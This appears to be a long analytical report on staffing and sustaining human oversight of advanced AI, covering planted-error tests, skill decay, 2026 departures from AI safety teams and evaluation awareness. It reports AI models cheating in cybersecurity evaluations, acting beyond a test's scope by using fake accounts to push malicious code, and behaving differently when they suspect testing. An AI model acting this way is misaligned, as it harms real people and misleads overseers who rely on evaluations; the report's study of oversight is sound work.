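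Evaluations have found that the record can be unreliable or incomplete. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommended combining results over time, because a single screener sees too few projected threats in a short period for a reliable score. It also called for a large, representative image library and for taking account of how hard each image is to spot. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Transportation Security Administration's results were incomplete because some airports had not submitted theirs. These evaluations concern how well the system measures screeners, and they don't establish that it helps them find more real weapons.

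To test whether reviewers catch errors, a small team at an oversight body could change a figure in an AI summary or delete a side effect from it, and keep a list of the changes. The team would tell the reviewer about the error as soon as she signed off, and correct it before the decision was issued. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, different work or more training. They would also test the AI agent, for example by asking it to summarize a deleted file and checking whether it says that it can't.

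If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a year, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent. If a team of ten catches 120 of 200, the range for the team is about 53 to 67 percent. An oversight body can therefore use planted errors to detect fairly quickly whether a team is getting worse, but if it ranked individual reviewers on one year's results, the differences between them would mostly be due to chance.

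Such a program also needs new planted errors regularly, or reviewers' scores may rise only because they know where to look. The most serious failure would be a planted error that ends up in a real decision, so someone other than the reviewer has to confirm that all of them have been removed.

### Scheduled work without AI

Aviation rules have long required pilots to keep practicing after they qualify. US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Outside the airlines, pilots who fly by instruments must generally have completed six instrument approaches in the past six months, and practiced holding and tracking a course. Naming the tasks is a good idea, since holding was the maneuver airline pilots flew worst in Gillen's study. But the rules do not require pilots to do all of these tasks by hand.

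Aviation regulators have mostly relied on advice to keep pilots practicing manual flying. Leonidov (2025) reports in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended in 2013 that airlines include hand flying in regular training and encourage it on ordinary flights where feasible. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots switch off the autopilot as often as was safe and practical. Leonidov adds that current rules do not specifically require manual practice more often than the annual checks, which tend to include only short stretches of it.

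Leonidov estimates how often pilots should practice with a simple formula for forgetting:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the skill a pilot starts with, R(t) is what remains after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. If mental skills decline by 30 percent in four months, λ is about 0.09 per month, and a pilot falls below 80 percent of the starting level after about two and a half months. However, Leonidov takes the 30 percent from the experiment with Boeing 747 pilots, which did not measure a decline. The formula is useful for thinking about intervals between practice, but nobody has the figures to apply it to review.

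An oversight body could require each reviewer to complete one file in ten without AI, and to build a safety table and draft an objection unaided at least once every three months. If a file takes 40 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a reviewer with 50 files would spend 1,100 hours on them instead of 1,000, an increase of 10 percent. The body could also use the unaided work to measure regularly how well reviewers perform without AI. Someone other than the reviewer should choose the unaided files, because the rule will achieve little if reviewers pick the easiest ones.

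Even regular work without AI may not be enough to preserve reviewers' judgment. The Polish endoscopists still often worked without it, but their detection rate fell. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular exercises without AI and moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, but they tested neither.

### Monitoring reviewers and designing their jobs

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, collects many other measures from earlier research and adds two untested ones of its own. The first is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher, since reviewers who stop asking questions have probably stopped reviewing. The second is to check whether an AI agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers get tired, which could mean that the system is adapting to weak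 oversight.

Organizations could also track how long reviewers spend on each file and how often they overrule the AI. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers may be paying less attention, or they may have become faster. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people will adjust to whatever their managers count. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look suspicious can leave a file open while doing something else.

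They also propose changes to the job itself. People who benefit from approving an AI's output shouldn't review it, and managers should drop targets that reward people for approving more work. Neither change depends on how alert a reviewer is. Gaube and colleagues would divide oversight into layers, with one person checking individual outputs, another looking for patterns across many cases, and a third checking compliance with the rules. The second person might notice an error too subtle to see in any single file. But the framework leaves open how organizations can sustain the expertise all three people need.

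Reviewers also have to want to do the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases, and they wanted to discuss their work with colleagues. The workshops didn't test whether these approaches catch more errors, and looking for known weaknesses could miss new ones.

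An oversight body can test such questions itself. It could randomly assign half of its files to a rule, such as having reviewers judge a file before seeing the AI's output, then plant errors in both halves and compare the share that reviewers catch. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 55 percent, it would need roughly 170 planted errors in each half, and somewhat more if a few reviewers handled most of the files. A large agency could do this within a year or two, but smaller bodies would have to run the trial together.

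## Staffing AI-safety oversight bodies

The bodies that oversee advanced AI are younger and smaller than drug regulators or aviation authorities. Few of their reviewers have long experience, and in 2026 several well-known safety researchers changed jobs. The evidence on how novices and veterans work with AI comes almost entirely from other fields, and only some of it applies to AI oversight.

### Who reviews advanced AI in late 2026

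The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI tests leading AI models before and after release. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Companies give it early access voluntarily, so it can warn them about a model but can't forbid a launch.

AISI has grown so fast that most of its reviewers must be fairly new there. In May 2024 it announced that its technical team had passed 30 researchers. If the team had about 30 then and has about 100 now, at least 70 joined after that date, even if nobody has left. Many brought experience from elsewhere. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI also recruits beginners, and one of its job advertisements invited applications from junior to principal level.

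Some of the work still seems to depend on individual skill. For The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reporter watched four experts try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. They asked in various ways, and when it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Other parts depend on software. AISI's tool Transect helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did over a long task, decide which parts to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the full transcript.

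The American counterpart is much smaller. The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. At an assumed $250,000 per employee, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

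The center's leadership has also changed often. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. The center has lost other staff and stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could mute the center's findings, while others think it could bring more prominence and money. If the center has stopped producing reports altogether, new evaluators will also have fewer past cases to learn from.

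The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the EU's AI Act it supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them, and it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

AI companies also have their own safety reviewers, who see more than any outsider and can sometimes stop a launch. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it failed the company's safety tests.

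### The departures of 2026

OpenAI lost one of its most experienced reviewers when David Robinson resigned. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had been at the company for three and a half years, which he said made him "among the longest-tenured employees", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Whoever writes the next report can read those 12, but may not be able to find out which doubts he and his colleagues considered and left out.

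Robinson's main complaint was about pace. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that its failures were growing as its systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

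Robinson described his former colleagues as smart and hardworking. If he is right about the pace, an equally experienced successor would have the same problem. US patent examiners approved more applications as their time per application shrank, and even skilled reviewers who rush from one launch to the next could become more lenient in the same way.

Anthropic also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril." Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he was not its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit in protest at the race between companies. By then, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a July letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken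 steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models.

A reorganization can break up an experienced team even if nobody resigns. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the team's seven members to other groups. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission, not to review its work, but a company could split up its reviewers in the same way.

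We can't estimate a turnover rate from these cases, because journalists notice the people who leave with a public warning and miss those who leave quietly or stay. The people who resigned in protest also did not say that AI had replaced them, so their departures are little evidence of whether companies are replacing experienced staff with juniors who use AI.

People who leave a company can also strengthen an outside body. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems, and explained the move in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). AISI built much of its team from people who had worked at AI companies. The field loses less from such moves than the company does, although a former employee can no longer look inside the company's newest models and may have to keep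 some of what they know confidential.

In an open letter on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern AI research, urged many more safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the employers' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that insiders have a reason to stay, because they have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which had just secured more than $200 million from Canada and Germany but, he wrote, lacked people.

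Whether his advice would improve oversight depends on what insiders can stop. If a company's reviewers can block a launch, as OpenAI's tests did with Astra, then losing the most careful ones removes a working check and leaves the decision to less experienced or less worried colleagues. If the company overrides them whenever a deadline is at stake, those reviewers would do more good at a body that can publish its findings. There are public examples of both.

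### What carries over from other fields

Long experience is rare in AI safety. Robinson was a veteran at OpenAI after three and a half years, whereas the Polish endoscopists whose detection rate fell had practiced for an average of 27.6 years. Replacing someone like Robinson can still be a serious loss. If the first few years matter most, as the experiments on radiologists suggested, oversight bodies lose the most when a new graduate replaces an evaluator who has three years' experience, and many of their evaluators have about that much.

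Know-how also goes out of date faster in AI-safety oversight. AISI has found that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete on its own doubles every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. It also found that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing power changes how capable the agent appears, so an evaluator who relies on last year's cap may underrate this year's model. At Lockheed, about 70 percent of the experience of building one airliner carried over to the next version. If the same share carried over between generations of AI models, and a new generation appeared every six months, 24 percent of what an evaluator learned from the first generation would still be useful after two years.

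Some lessons from testing one model remain useful for later ones. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its cybersecurity evaluations. In an earlier test, an AI agent inside a supposedly sealed environment worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its staff. Someone who has seen such things will check any developer's next model for cheating and the next environment for leaks. In a departing evaluator's last weeks, it is therefore generally worth recording these habits of suspicion before the quirks of a model that will soon be obsolete.

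Like other reviewers, AI evaluators may not learn that they cleared something dangerous until it causes harm. But unlike drug reviewers, they can run the same case again.

An accident occurred at AISI in July 2026 during a test that gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity puzzle in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

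AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation and studied it repeatedly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The evaluators learned this about the model within weeks, while a drug reviewer might need years to learn something comparable about a drug.

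Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed on why. Training could have improved, or the newer models could have realized they were being tested. Both expert teams had studied the same incident in detail, so inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

### Models that suspect a test

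An AI model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested. The experiments on mammograms and aneurysms had no similar problem, because an X-ray doesn't change when a radiologist looks at it. AISI's pre-release testing indicates that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026).

In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states goes through each transcript, and an AI judge scores it. The judge found that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped at least one of its choices in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness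 changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it classifies as real and in none it classifies as tests. If it classifies 43 percent of evaluation runs as tests, evaluators will see about 6 cases of misbehavior per 100 runs. If it classifies 90 percent as tests, they will see 1. The model would be equally dangerous in both cases, but the second evaluation would make it look much safer.

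Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 seems to have attacked real people partly because it had concluded they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A novice can apply that rule, but there is no written rule yet for how far to trust a clean result. Until there is one, oversight bodies will depend on people who have seen clean results turn out to be wrong.

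### The case for AI reviewers

All of this assumes that people will keep doing the reviewing. AI may soon do it better than any veteran. If so, an oversight body that spends years training people is preparing them for a job that won't exist.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 leading systems and found AI matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of areas, and models have improved a great deal since. Human reviewers can also make a good AI's results worse. In the trial with US doctors, the AI alone scored higher than the doctors who consulted it. AI reviewers also don't get bored after half an hour or leave to work for the companies they oversee.

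Scale may be the best argument for using AI in oversight. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts after several Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those for similar cases. At one minute per transcript and 1,600 working hours a year, one person would need about 96 years to read the flagged transcripts. A team of 12 experienced reviewers would need eight years, so for this kind of work the choice is between AI review and no review.

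The speed of AI progress also strengthens the argument. If a good evaluator takes several years to train, and the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every few months, AI could overtake trainees long before they become good evaluators.

### Who checks the AI reviewer

The same search also shows why the argument is incomplete. Anthropic's first attempt, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts and used an AI agent to find the relevant ones. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model had had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. The AI had not misread a transcript. The search was incomplete, and nobody noticed until August, when staff were assembling files to share with METR, an outside reviewer.

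The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but with only four cases, the true catch rate could be as low as about 40 percent. The search's designers also knew about the four incidents beforehand, which may have made those incidents easier to find than unknown ones.

A body could better estimate an AI reviewer's catch rate by planting many incidents that the reviewer has not seen. People can readily plant copies of known dangers, but planting new kinds requires a person or a system that can imagine what nobody has looked for yet, which is the skill in question. The AI reviewer may also detect signs that it is being tested, so its catch rate on planted incidents could differ from its catch rate in daily use.

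Using a second AI to check the first would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose the first AI misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous transcripts. If a second AI also misses 10 percent, but for unrelated reasons, 10 would go undetected. If the second AI has similar training and misses 60 of the same 100, those 60 would go undetected. A human reviewer who misses 40 percent of dangerous transcripts, but for reasons unrelated to the first AI's, would leave 40 undetected. The human would therefore be a better check on the first AI than the similarly trained AI, despite being a much weaker reviewer overall.

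A central question is therefore how similar the mistakes of today's models are. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same kind of invalid reasoning about simulated people in models from several companies, so an AI reviewer from a rival company might accept an excuse it would have made itself. But a model can recognize a bad argument in someone else's work and still use it in its own. People also share blind spots, especially if they all trained at the same few companies.

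Some oversight bodies already test the tools used for oversight. AISI has a team that attacks the monitoring systems AI companies use internally, to see what gets past them, and it has developed a statistical method for judging whether AI graders are reliable. This work needs far fewer people than reading transcripts does, but they have to be highly skilled.

On current evidence, AI should do most of the reading, and people should decide what it looks for, test how well it finds those things, and judge what it means when the AI finds nothing. The case for keeping experienced evaluators would be much weaker if AI reviewers repeatedly caught more hidden incidents than they did, including types that neither had seen before. Nobody has run such trials yet, so we don't know whether AI reviewers would do better.

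### What the law asks of reviewers

The EU AI Act has the most explicit rules on competence. Organizations that use high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring or credit scoring, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also explicitly requires the systems' makers to enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

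The Act also requires each member state to give its supervising authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. It sets no minimum years of experience and requires no test of how well reviewers catch errors. An authority could therefore comply with a team of well-educated novices and would have no legal reason to check how they perform without AI.

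US rules require less. In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the AP reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. A House committee had advanced a bill in June that would write the US center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A secure legal basis might make the center's jobs more attractive to people with other offers. In October, Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argued that the government must start rebuilding its own AI expertise now. Rebuilding will take longer if fewer experienced staff remain to train new ones.

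### How long a depleted team takes to recover

In this hypothetical example, a wave of departures reduces an oversight body from 12 veterans to 3. Each veteran can mentor two novices at a time, and a novice needs two years to become independent. Novices who become independent count as veterans and can mentor others. A quarter of the veterans and a quarter of the novices leave at the end of each year. The body takes on as many novices as its veterans can mentor until it needs fewer. The figures are averages, so they include fractions of people.

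| Start of year | Veterans | Novices in training | Hired that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 13 | 13 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 12.1 | – | – |

The body has 12 veterans again after six years and about 29 hires. Recovery takes this long because a quarter of the staff leave each year. For every veteran and two novices, about 1.7 people (56 percent) remain after two years, all of them now independent. The number of veterans therefore grows by a factor of about 1.7 every two years and takes three two-year rounds to quadruple.

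Progress is also uneven. After the first year, the body has fewer veterans than when the program started, because some have left and no novice has finished training. A manager who judged the program at that point might cancel it.

After six years, the recovered team includes, on average, only about 0.5 of the original three members, and about seven of its 12 members have just two years of practice. Most of the team learned from people who had been novices a few years earlier, much as in Ide's model.

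The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time and keeps the rest:

| Change | Years until the body has 12 veterans |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Six veterans stay instead of three | 4 |
| 15 percent of staff leave each year | 4 |
| 35 percent leave each year | 12 |
| Each veteran mentors three novices | 4 |
| Each veteran mentors one novice | 24 |
| Novices need three years | 18 |

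If about 42 percent of staff left each year, the body could recover only by hiring veterans from outside. None of these rates comes from an actual AI oversight body. AISI grew from just over 30 researchers to more than 100 in about two and a half years, much faster than the illustration allows, because it hired many people who already had relevant experience.

### Staffing choices and their costs

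Persuading a few more veterans to stay is probably the cheapest measure. Starting with three more veterans saves two years, and a body could offer them better pay, a shorter week or a role that is mostly teaching. But a public body may not be able to match an AI company's offer, and money won't keep people who leave because management ignores their findings.

An oversight body needs to protect mentoring time even when it has a backlog, because cutting each veteran's novices from two to one stretches the recovery from 6 years to 24. But mentoring immediately reduces the time available for reviews. If each novice takes up one day of a veteran's five-day week, two novices leave three days for reviews, so the three remaining veterans do the work of 1.8 full-time reviewers. Companies decide when to release their models, so an evaluator who is teaching on the day a model arrives may have to examine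 it less thoroughly. A body that can't delay a launch may have to test fewer models and say publicly which ones it skipped.

Experienced people from AI companies can fill the gap faster than novices. Hiring three of them at the start would have the same effect as keeping three more veterans, if they can review and teach right away. They know how the systems are built and where a company might cut corners. But they may also share their former employer's assumptions, hope to return there, or hold a financial stake in it. A body could keep them off their former employer's models for a year or two, but because there are so few leading companies, this would exclude them from much of the most important work.

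Oversight bodies can also lend each other staff. Britain and the United States included transfers of expert staff in their 2024 agreement to test models together, and the two countries' institutes have since jointly assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3. One borrowed evaluator makes a real difference to a team of three, but the arrangement depends on politics and on both sides having people to spare. Bodies that train and test together may also start to overlook the same things, which defeats part of the purpose of having several.

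If AI does most of the transcript reading, veterans can have more time to teach. An oversight body should prefer a reviewing model from a different developer than the model under review, and have people read a random sample of the transcripts the AI cleared. Novices should read part of that sample before they see the AI's verdict. These practices make review slower and more expensive than leaving all the reading to AI, and managers will find them hard to defend in months when the sample reveals no missed problems.

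Hiring before veterans leave is more effective than any of these repairs. With the same turnover, a body that still has 12 veterans can keep that number by hiring five or six novices every year, with about nine in training at any time. It would be paying these trainees even while its reviews are going well. If AI reviewers prove reliable within a few years, much of that training will have been unnecessary and the body will have lost some salaries. But if it stops hiring and the AI reviewers turn out to have a serious blind spot, it could need six years to rebuild the team that might have found it.
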